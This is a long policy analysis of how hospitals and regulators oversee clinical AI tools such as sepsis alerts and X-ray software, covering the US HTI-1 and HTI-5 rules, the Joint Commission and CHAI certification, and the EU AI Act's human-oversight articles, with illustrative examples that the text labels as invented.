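Suppose that 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 25% of those whose sepsis is hard to recognise. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts for the 1,000 obvious cases but only 40% for the 500 difficult ones:

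| | Obvious cases | Difficult cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 800 | 200 | 130 | 13% |
| No prompt confirmation | 200 | 300 | 95 | 19% |

Statistical adjustment would remove this gap if the records showed which cases were difficult. They often don't, because doctors notice things that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks. Differences between clinicians are just as hard to measure. The bias could also understate the benefit of a prompt response. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients most likely to die, the real benefit is larger than 3.3 points.

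The TREWS result is still encouraging, but a trial that randomised wards or hospitals to receive the alert would be much more convincing. It could also measure the harm from false alarms, including unnecessary antibiotics for patients who don't have sepsis.

A trial in Thailand came closer to this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers at one hospital randomised groups of patients to an AI alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. Since the trial was randomised, the alert probably caused most of this difference. Earlier treatment should save some lives, but antibiotic timing is weaker evidence than a count of deaths. Only three of the review's 11 studies, including this trial and the TREWS study, examined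 the effects of alerts in real care.

### What HTI-1 makes developers disclose

Few hospitals have Michigan's capacity to test a model themselves, so the US government tried to give all of them basic facts about the tools in their record software. It used a certification programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department. The programme is separate from the FDA's review of devices, which include time-critical alarms. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

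ONC's HTI-1 rule introduced the term "predictive decision support intervention" for technology that supports decisions using a model that has learned relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition does not depend on the technology's risk or purpose, as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out. It therefore covers a sepsis score whether or not the FDA would treat the score as a device.

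Since January 2025, developers of certified record software have had to disclose facts about these tools, which ONC calls source attributes. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 31 for predictive tools and 13 for "evidence-based" ones, such as a reminder that follows a clinical guideline. For a sepsis alert, the 31 attributes could answer questions like these:

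| Subject of the disclosure | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Who built the model, and who paid for it? |
| Intended and out-of-scope uses | Is it meant for intensive care patients? |
| Training data and inputs | Do antibiotic orders raise the score? |
| Validation and performance | Did anyone test it at other hospitals? |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Who checks whether its accuracy is declining? |

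Developers also have to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply. But HTI-1 does not set a minimum accuracy, and none of the 31 attributes is the share of sepsis cases a tool detects, so a developer could comply fully while selling a model as weak as the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

The record developer has to provide this information only for tools it supplies. According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, these include another company's model if the developer offers it as part of the certified product. If a hospital builds its own model, the record software must have fields for the attributes, but the record developer doesn't have to fill them in.

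Users of the software can see the disclosures. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the disclosures must be in plain language and that users may reach them on the screen or through a link. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to tell their managers and health record developers to "show me the source attributes!"

### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

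In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes for both kinds of tool and the risk management requirement for predictive ones. It finalised the change on October 26, 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. The HTI-1 requirements remain in the regulations until HTI-5 takes effect on December 28.

HTI-5 covers much more than AI. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as far less sweeping than the proposal. The final rule still includes the proposed AI changes, so developers will no longer have to display source attributes or meet the risk management requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The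 government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion.

ASTP/ONC gave its reasons in the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. The office also knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. When it introduced HTI-1, it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis models, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing.

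The proposal also raised a concern about fairness, since the requirements applied to certified record software but not to many technology companies selling similar AI tools. ONC lacks the authority to regulate all of those companies. The complaint is reasonable, but it could equally support extending the requirements to the other companies.

Most commenters on the AI provisions opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that the main readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record developers, welcomed several of the rule's changes to certification.

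### Whether anyone reads the disclosures

The claim that nobody has opened a source attribute rests on weak evidence. ONC cited no study of usage. Its evidence about clinicians was a letter from the EHR Association, whose members wanted fewer requirements. The letter dates from April 2025, less than four months after the disclosures became mandatory. Record software can log which screens people open, so the developers could probably have supplied usage figures. A sample of those logs from a few dozen hospitals would have been a much better basis for the decision.

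The missing $3 billion is not very informative either, because a hospital may take years to replace a sepsis model and the office looked for results within the first year. But supporters do not seem to have produced evidence that the disclosures changed a purchase or protected a patient.

It is quite plausible that clinicians rarely read the labels. A nurse who opened one after a sepsis alert would find the model's sensitivity and a description of its training data. These facts are the same for every patient, so she can't use them to judge whether this alert is false. She would learn more from taking the patient's blood pressure. Knowing that seven alerts in eight are false might stop her from trusting the model too much, but it might also lead her to ignore the model.

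The source attributes contain only general information about the model. Information about the individual case, like the traffic-light ratings in the trial of ChatGPT's advice, may be more useful at the bedside.

A hospital deciding whether to buy or switch on a model can use this information much more easily. If it learns that antibiotic orders raise a sepsis score, it can ask how often the alert arrives before the doctor has acted. If the developer tested the model only at large teaching hospitals, a small community hospital knows to run its own test first. The purchasing team has weeks to read the label, and its decision affects every patient.

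Even so, publishing the facts does not ensure that hospitals act on them. The Michigan results appeared in 2021, yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic model in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released a better one. The first model reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, so some organisations may have tested it locally and been satisfied, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

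ONC was therefore probably right that the disclosures do little for clinicians during care, but this is a poor reason to take them away from hospitals. The developer already knows most of these facts, and sharing them takes far less work than having each hospital discover them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large health system can insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who can test the model.

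## The Joint Commission and CHAI certification of hospitals

Once the federal disclosure rule ends, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor tested a model will have to ask the vendor. Someone at the hospital must also understand the answer, decide whether the model suits the local patients, and notice if the model stops working. Since June 2026 the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, has offered a voluntary certification to organisations that can show they have the people and procedures to do this work. The certification does not evaluate the AI products themselves.

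The Joint Commission, founded in 1951, evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to write guidance on AI and then build a certification based on that guidance (Joint Commission, 2025). CHAI is a nonprofit founded by clinicians, and its roughly 3,000 members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups.

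Examining the hospital makes sense because some risks arise only there. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed a much lower alert threshold at Michigan than at Emory.

Hospitals are also responsible for many tools by default. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) traces part of the gap in federal oversight to the FDA's decision to focus enforcement on automated tools with no physician in the loop. Tools with a physician in the loop get less federal attention, so the hospital is often the only organisation that can find out whether the physician's review works.

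### The seven elements of the 2025 guidance

Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* came out in September 2025. It is a short document that covers everything from diagnostic software to billing tools, and its recommendations fall under seven elements:

| Element | Main recommendations to the hospital | Bearing on clinicians' use of AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and governance | Put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep the board informed | Include clinical expertise in the governance team, as appropriate |
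| 2. Privacy and transparency | Protect patient data and tell patients about AI | Be open with staff about how the hospital uses AI |
| 3. Data security | Encrypt data and limit what vendors can do with it | None |
| 4. Quality monitoring | Ask vendors for validation evidence, then keep testing the tools | Check tools that inform clinical decisions more often |
| 5. Safety-event reporting | Report AI-related events in confidence to an independent organisation | Treat unsafe recommendations as safety events |
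| 6. Risk and bias | Check that tools suit the hospital's own patients | None |
| 7. Education and training | Train users for their role and for the specific tool | Teach the tool's limits and where to find information about it |

Training is the most direct provision on clinicians. It is clearly worth doing, but planted errors still misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial after 20 hours of it. A hospital's training records show who attended, but they are weak evidence that clinicians would reject wrong advice.

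The provisions on local validation concern the model. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask whether the vendor is willing to tune or validate it on a sample representative of the setting where staff will use it. The hospital should also ensure that its tools are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data". The "and/or" allows a vendor to tune a model on local data without anyone testing the result.

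The guidance's monitoring recommendations come closest to covering what clinicians do. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend regular testing, a dashboard, comparison of outputs with known values, and an assessment of "use-case relevant outcomes". A careful hospital could take those outcomes to include how often doctors follow wrong advice, but a hospital could also follow the guidance while tracking only the model's accuracy.

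The introduction describes over-reliance as a risk that could diminish human judgment and lead to "depersonalized care and potential ethical dilemmas". It omits the more concrete danger that a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation and the patient gets the wrong treatment. None of the seven elements includes a duty to count overrides, measure how often clinicians catch wrong recommendations, or test for automation bias.

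Event reporting could fill a small part of this gap. Hospitals should record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems, and share the details without identifying themselves or their patients. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, also sees an urgent need for processes to identify and track such events. But a doctor can report a wrong recommendation only if she recognises it, so the reports will include few of the errors that clinicians missed, unless a patient was visibly harmed. A rise in voluntary reports could also mean either that the software has got worse or that staff have become more alert.

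Under the guidance, hospitals should also notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues point out that the hard questions are all about when those qualifiers apply, since doctors don't normally ask for consent to each device they use. Patients may well want to know, but disclosure will rarely help catch an error, because few patients can tell whether a recommendation is wrong.

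### CHAI's playbooks and risk ratings

In May 2026 CHAI (2026) released playbooks that turn the guidance into practical steps. More than 150 health AI leaders contributed to them through workshops and working groups. The playbooks cover eight subjects: policy, organisational structures, resources, the AI lifecycle, risk and impact assessments, data management, outside vendors, and training and feedback.

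CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for health centres in New York, summarises the steps for adopting a tool. An organisation runs the tool silently on current patients, trains the users and tries it in a small pilot before relying on it. The lifecycle playbook's topics include "clinician override". The slides rate training on the specific tool as a "must have" and general AI literacy as "nice to have", and advise organisations to track who completes the training.

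CHAI also has a standard form, called a model card, that documents a model's intended use and possible risks, and a registry where healthcare companies can look up completed cards, according to Healthcare Dive. The cards could replace some of the information that hospitals will lose along with the federal rule, but CHAI can only encourage vendors to submit them.

Another of CHAI's tools rates a product's risk before deployment. Reviewers using version 2, which CHAI was still presenting in July 2026, rated each of several factors as low, medium or high risk. One factor was "Human in the Loop":

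| Risk rating | Review before anyone acts on the output |
|---|---|
| Low | A relevant expert always reviews it |
| Medium | Expert review is optional |
| High | No provider ever reviews it |

This gives credit for review before anyone has measured whether it works. Review can add errors overall if clinicians catch too few of the model's mistakes, but the product would get the same low rating whether they caught 90% or 10% of them.

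Assuming that human review lowers risk does limited damage, because other factors can still be rated high. Software that a health professional uses as part of a clinical judgement, for example, gets a high rating for closeness to the patient. Heldenberg (2026), in *CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool (v3) Scores AI on 19 Named Risk Modifiers*, explains that in version 3 even one high rating is a reason for a deeper review. Heldenberg, whose company sells AI interpreting, also describes a factor called "Decision Autonomy". In CHAI's example of a scheduling chatbot, this factor stays low because a person confirms each appointment, so version 3 still seems to assume that human review lowers risk.

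Each hospital still decides what the deeper review should involve. CHAI (2026) said in September that its working group was focusing on ways to reduce risk and that dedicated work on risk assessment and risk monitoring would come later.

### What a surveyor examines

The certification launched a few days after the playbooks. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas of standards:

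- how the organisation governs its use of AI
- how it manages data
- what it does to reduce risk and bias
- how it checks that its tools are safe, that they work and that staff use them responsibly
- what it tells patients and teaches staff

The certification has no separate heading for confidential event reporting, one of the seven elements in the guidance, though monitoring may cover it. The programme does not validate or certify individual products and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, does not judge which uses of AI are appropriate. A hospital whose governance met the standards could therefore be certified while using a mediocre model for a doubtful purpose.

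Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that hospitals seeking certification need evidence of written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for handling risk and bias, staff training, and support for patient consent. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that organisations also need to keep some kind of registry of their AI products, track changes to them, and monitor quality and safety.

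The surveyor then checks whether the paperwork matches practice with a "tracer", a method the Joint Commission also uses in ordinary hospital surveys. Joel Klein, an executive at Hackensack Meridian Health, the New Jersey health system that was certified first, described one in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The surveyor picked a tool from the inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data Hackensack used to evaluate the tool, the steps Hackensack took to introduce it, and its risk rating.

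The surveyor also interviewed people who used the tool. Klein said the questions included whether they follow it "slavishly", whether they know it exists, and whether it helps or hinders their work. An emergency nurse answered that staff treat the output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

These interviews are the best part of the process for judging human oversight. A surveyor may hear that nobody opens the tool, or that everyone clicks "accept", which no policy document would reveal. But the nurse's answer, though sensible, describes an attitude rather than behavior. Clinicians who over-rely on a tool don't necessarily know it, and few would admit it to a surveyor.

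No public account of the certification mentions a requirement that hospitals count overrides, measure their catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians catch), or test clinicians with wrong advice. During the tracer, the Joint Commission could also ask a hospital to show the last 20 occasions when the tool was wrong and what the clinician did each time. A hospital that could answer would already be measuring its catch rate, at least roughly.

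### A chest pain tool in a certified hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends which emergency patients with chest pain can safely go home. The governance committee adds it to the inventory and reads the vendor's model card. The committee then rates the software as high risk on consequences of failure, since a patient with a missed heart attack may die, and low risk on human review, because a doctor makes every discharge decision.

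The hospital next runs the software silently on 1,000 patients, so that it produces recommendations but doctors can't see them. It follows the patients for 30 days and finds that the software would have wrongly sent home ten who needed treatment. The committee accepts this, trains the doctors, and starts a pilot in which they see the recommendations for another 1,000 patients. The figures are invented:

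| Per 1,000 patients with chest pain | Silent test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly recommends going home | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor sends the patient home | 4 | 7 |
| Doctor keeps the patient in | 6 | 3 |

The software is equally accurate in both periods, so a dashboard tracking its accuracy would show no change. But among the patients for whom it was wrong, three more went home. The doctors may have trusted the software over their own doubts.

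The hospital has nearly everything it needs to make this comparison, since it recorded the doctors' decisions in both periods and followed up the patients. CHAI's lifecycle includes the silent test, the pilot and an assessment of the tool's "usefulness and adoption". The tool would probably rate very well on adoption, because the doctors are following its advice.

A hospital can show the surveyor its contract, silent test results, risk rating, training records and dashboard, and its doctors can say they use their own judgement. This could satisfy the surveyor even if no one has compared the tool's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

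Even if someone made the comparison, a difference between seven out of ten and four out of ten could easily be due to chance. A single hospital might need years to collect enough wrong recommendations to be sure, but several hospitals using the same software could pool their cases and get an answer much sooner. The committee would also have to count the patients the software helped, such as those doctors would have sent home without its correct warning.

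Hospitals may also have a legal reason not to measure how often clinicians catch an AI tool's errors. Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to draw on the guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care, and note that a doctor facing a lawsuit could use it to argue that the organisation is responsible. A hospital that measured a poor catch rate and kept using the tool would have created evidence against itself. Not knowing the rate would hardly be a safe defence either, but a clear requirement to measure it would remove much of the temptation to avoid finding out.

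### The plan for independent laboratories

CHAI had earlier proposed a network of private assurance laboratories that would share the work of testing, vetting algorithms so that hospitals could rely on the results. Palmieri and colleagues see a good case for doing much of this work once rather than at each hospital. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of examining every new doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency issues an equivalent licence for AI.

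The Biden administration was aligned with the laboratory plan, but the Trump administration opposes it. The objection is that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and become a de facto regulator. Palmieri and colleagues cite a Politico report for this, published on October 1, 2025, two weeks after the hospital guidance.

CHAI's documents had already shifted in emphasis by then. A June 2024 draft was titled *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024), while a March 2025 version with the same revision history was titled *Responsible AI Guide* (2025). The new title suits advice to hospitals better than rules for a laboratory, although CHAI may have changed it for other reasons.

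The worry about industry influence is reasonable. Companies that sell AI tools have an interest in what the tests measure, and large ones can send staff to every working group. Open membership doesn't give every member equal influence, though CHAI points out that anyone can join and that it works by consensus. The contributor list for the third version of its risk tool is more reassuring, because most of the 34 people on it work for health systems or universities and a minority work for vendors.

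Certifying hospitals avoids part of the problem because the Joint Commission doesn't have to pass or fail any vendor's product, but thousands of hospitals may each have to repeat similar tests. The laboratories would not have settled the question of oversight either if they had tested only the algorithms. They could have recruited doctors and measured how those doctors handled a product's mistakes, which few hospitals can do alone, but each hospital would still need to check that its own staff do about as well.

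### The cost to small hospitals

Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues expect these small hospitals to buy ready-made tools and trust the vendor, because they may not be able to afford an independent bias audit. Continuous monitoring is probably among the most expensive recommendations, since someone has to keep collecting outcomes and comparing them with the model's predictions.

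The Joint Commission's final standards let each organisation decide how to meet the principles. The Joint Commission had considered setting rules for the make-up of AI committees, but William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that in some places the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, the Joint Commission planned a single programme for institutions of all sizes that would take each applicant's size and resources into account. CHAI set up working groups with community health centres and offers its templates for free.

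This flexibility should make the certificate attainable for a rural clinic, and a clinic with a simple inventory and one responsible person is safer than a clinic with neither. But it also makes the certificate less informative, because a patient can't tell from it whether a hospital tested its chest pain software on thousands of local patients or relied on the vendor's figures and an annual review.

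A more useful concession might be to ask small hospitals to test the model less and examine how staff use it more. They can't easily repeat a vendor's validation study, but a doctor and a nurse could review 20 cases in an afternoon and discuss whether staff followed advice they should have rejected. The result would be rough, but it would give the hospital information the vendor doesn't have.

### Uptake and what hospitals monitor

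Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced its certification on July 29. Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks, but that the health system had been using its governance framework for four years. It has 18 hospitals and is one of the largest health systems in New Jersey, so its quick success is weak evidence of how a small hospital would fare. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said that many of its member health systems were preparing to follow.

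Certification is voluntary, and hospitals pay a fee that depends on their type and size. They lose little by declining. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements, which hospitals must meet to bill insurers. Making even a few of the standards compulsory would probably change practice more than a voluntary award for hospitals that already do well.

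Surveys suggest that health systems are more likely to have an AI committee than detailed knowledge of what their AI tools are doing. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey by the health IT association CHIME and the company Censinet, in which 84% of health systems had some form of AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in clinical settings. Some of the rest may keep a list by hand, but a manual list can easily miss a feature that a vendor switches on in an update. CHAI's slides put the share of health systems with a formal governance framework below 30%, without giving a source. That figure and the 84% could both be right if many committees have no framework to apply.

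Testing is also uneven. Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to research in *Health Affairs* that Palmieri and colleagues cite. These figures don't show how many of its models each hospital tested or whether it repeated the tests. They also concern the models' outputs, so a hospital could count towards both percentages without having reviewed any clinicians' decisions.

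Clinicians often don't know how their organisation handles AI governance. A Wolters Kluwer report found that 27% did, while more than 80% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey used AI professionally, Healthcare Dive notes. Doctors who don't know that their organisation has a governance committee are unlikely to report bad recommendations to it.

*AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends explicit "go/no-go thresholds" before a tool goes live. A hospital could apply that idea to its clinicians as well as its models, for example by extending a pilot until it has evidence that doctors reject most of the tool's dangerous errors. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped develop the playbooks, named "maintaining meaningful human oversight" as an area where AI governance still needs to evolve.

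## The EU AI Act and medical device law on human oversight

The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary for American hospitals, but the EU AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk AI a legal requirement. The Act was adopted in 2024 and covers AI in many industries. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires hospitals and other deploying organisations to assign suitable people to oversee them. Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The start date is now August 2028, and a reform under negotiation could remove medical devices from most of the Act before then.

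A hypothetical product illustrates what the two articles would mean in practice. A company sells software that marks possible lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on chest X-rays. The software scores each mark from 0 to 100, and a radiologist writes the final report.

### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a high-risk system "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. Oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. Article 14 lists five things the developer must enable the system's overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

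Clause (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring how it works. For example, the company might have to tell radiologists that its software often misses nodules behind the heart. Monitoring is harder for radiologists, because one who sees a few nodules a day won't notice that the software's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 85%. Someone at the hospital would need to look at the pooled results.

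Clause (b) names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations. This is a modest requirement, since awareness alone may not change behaviour, as the Pakistani trial suggests. A company could argue that a warning on the login screen meets the requirement.

Clause (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A radiologist might take a score of 80 for a mark on a scan to mean an 80% chance of cancer, when it only means that the software ranks the mark above most others. The company could prevent that mistake by showing what share of marks with similar scores turned out to be cancer.

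Under clause (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is technically easy with the lung software, because the radiologist writes the report and can ignore any mark. The obstacles are more likely to be practical, such as a form that requires a written reason for every mark she dismisses.

Clause (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or using a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. This suits a robot better than software that marks X-rays, but a hospital might need to switch the software off after a faulty update. Switching it off is safe only if enough radiologists are on duty to read the X-rays without it.

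Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deploying organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. There is no such rule for a cancer diagnosis, and requiring two radiologists for every X-ray would be expensive and perhaps unnecessary. But the biometric rule shows that lawmakers were able to prescribe a concrete review procedure.

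### What Article 26 requires of hospitals

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Even a trained radiologist could therefore argue that her hospital is breaking the law if she has 30 seconds per X-ray or gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software.

The hospital must also follow the software's instructions for use and monitor the software according to them, so its monitoring duties depend heavily on what the company writes. If the instructions call for a monthly comparison of radiologists' reports with later scans, the hospital has a clear task, but if they cover only technical malfunctions, it has no clear duty to check how radiologists respond to the marks. If the hospital has reason to believe that the software may be dangerous even when staff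 follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities.

Hospitals must keep any automatic software logs they control for a period that suits the product's purpose, normally at least six months. Six months would be too short for the lung software, because a missed nodule may come to light only a year or two later, when the patient has symptoms. A hospital that had deleted the logs could not find out whether the software had marked the nodule.

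Article 26 does not require hospitals to count how often their staff catch the software's errors. A separate duty to teach staff about AI has also become weaker. Since July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### How medical software becomes high-risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most medical AI qualifies through product safety law instead. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains the two conditions for qualifying this way. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

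The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is one of those laws. It uses notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to check products. Most devices in the lowest class, class I, don't need one. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The lung software would therefore need a notified body and would be high-risk. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that being high-risk does not change the software's class under device law.

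The Medical Device Regulation has no general article on human oversight, but some of its requirements overlap with human oversight. Developers must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, including errors caused by the device's design or the place where people use it. They must also take account of users' knowledge, experience and training. They usually show that they have done this through usability testing.

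Developers must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which uses clinical data to verify that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients when used as the developer intends. The developer decides how much clinical evidence is appropriate and must justify that decision. Since a radiologist is part of the lung software's intended use, a strict notified body could already ask for a study of radiologists using it. But the regulation does not mention automation bias or specifically require results on cases where the software was wrong.

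### One product under both laws

*MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices and its AI board, confirms that both laws can apply to the same product and that one notified body may assess the product under both. OpenRegulatory explains that the developer can add the AI Act material to its existing quality system and technical file if the result fully covers both laws.

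For the lung software, the evidence on oversight would be spread across several documents:

| Evidence | Document | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists understand the marks and scores | Usability file, under device law | Notified body |
| Patients benefit when radiologists use the software | Clinical evaluation report, under device law | Notified body |
| The software has suitable oversight measures | Technical documentation, under Annex IV of the AI Act | Notified body |
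| The hospital knows what it has to do | Instructions for use, under both laws | Notified body |
| Competent people oversee the software | The hospital's own records, under Article 26 | National authority, if it investigates |

The technical documentation is the most natural place for a catch rate. Annex IV requires the company to assess which oversight measures the system needs, and to include signed test reports and the metrics it used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight.

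The notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and where appropriate it must run adequate tests itself if the company's don't satisfy it. It could therefore ask the company to show radiologists X-rays with wrong marks and count how many of those marks they reject. But neither law specifically requires such a test, and a notified body used to checking accuracy figures and usability files may not think of it.

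The last row of the table is the weakest. The notified body assesses the company and its product before sale, but nobody has to check beforehand that a particular hospital has given its radiologists enough time and training.

### Start dates after the Digital Omnibus

High-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to start on August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them by a year. Lawmakers gave late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as the reasons. The main dates for medical AI are now:

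| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
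| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices and other products under Annex I |

The second deadline could affect Article 14, because the Commission can limit any of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products such as medical devices. It can do so only if another product law offers at least equal protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This power does not cover Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to relax the hospital's duties under that article.

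Products on sale before the deadline are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. If the company first sells its lung software in July 2028, for example, it can keep selling that model under this exemption. This is reasonable for an X-ray machine that stays the same for ten years, but it gives AI companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off major improvements, which could include a better way for radiologists to check the software's marks.

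### The proposal to move medical devices

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change as part of a reform of device law, which would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the reform's better-known parts, including looser classification for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification.

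The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few articles apply directly to products in Section B, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 is among them. Under the Omnibus, the sector's own laws are meant to incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course".

A version of Article 14 might therefore return through device law, but Article 26, which requires hospitals to appoint competent overseers with enough authority and support, is outside that range. The Medical Device Regulation mostly regulates the companies that make and sell devices, so the hospital's duty might have no replacement at EU level.

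If the looser classification moved some AI software down to class I and that software no longer needed a notified body, it would also stop being high-risk by the product route, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

Disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal on the Omnibus in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lawmakers later moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. To avoid a gap, they also ordered the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. A similar deadline would make moving medical devices to Section B less risky.

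The device reform is not yet law. Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that national health ministers agreed on their own position on December 8, 2026. The full Parliament was due to vote the same month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Until Parliament and the ministers agree on a common text, medical devices stay in Section A and the August 2028 date still applies.

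The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, complains in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' position would lower the safety requirements for AI. This suggests that the ministers kept the move to Section B or something close to it.

### Standards for testing oversight

The AI Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a developer follows one, its product is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A standard could therefore specify the evidence needed to show compliance with Article 14, such as how many users a developer should test and how many wrong outputs those users should see.

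No such standard exists yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a developer organises and documents its work. The other standards are still in development.

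Some national authorities have published their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA. Such advice can help a developer prepare, but only a harmonised standard brings the legal presumption of conformity. If the standard on oversight arrives late or doesn't cover testing with users, each company and its notified body will have to decide what is enough, and a company could look for a notified body that asks for less.

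### Whether oversight must be possible or effective

The main dispute over Article 14 is whether a developer only has to make oversight possible or also has to show that it works. For the lung software, the two readings would call for very different evidence:

| Clause | Oversight is possible | Oversight is effective |
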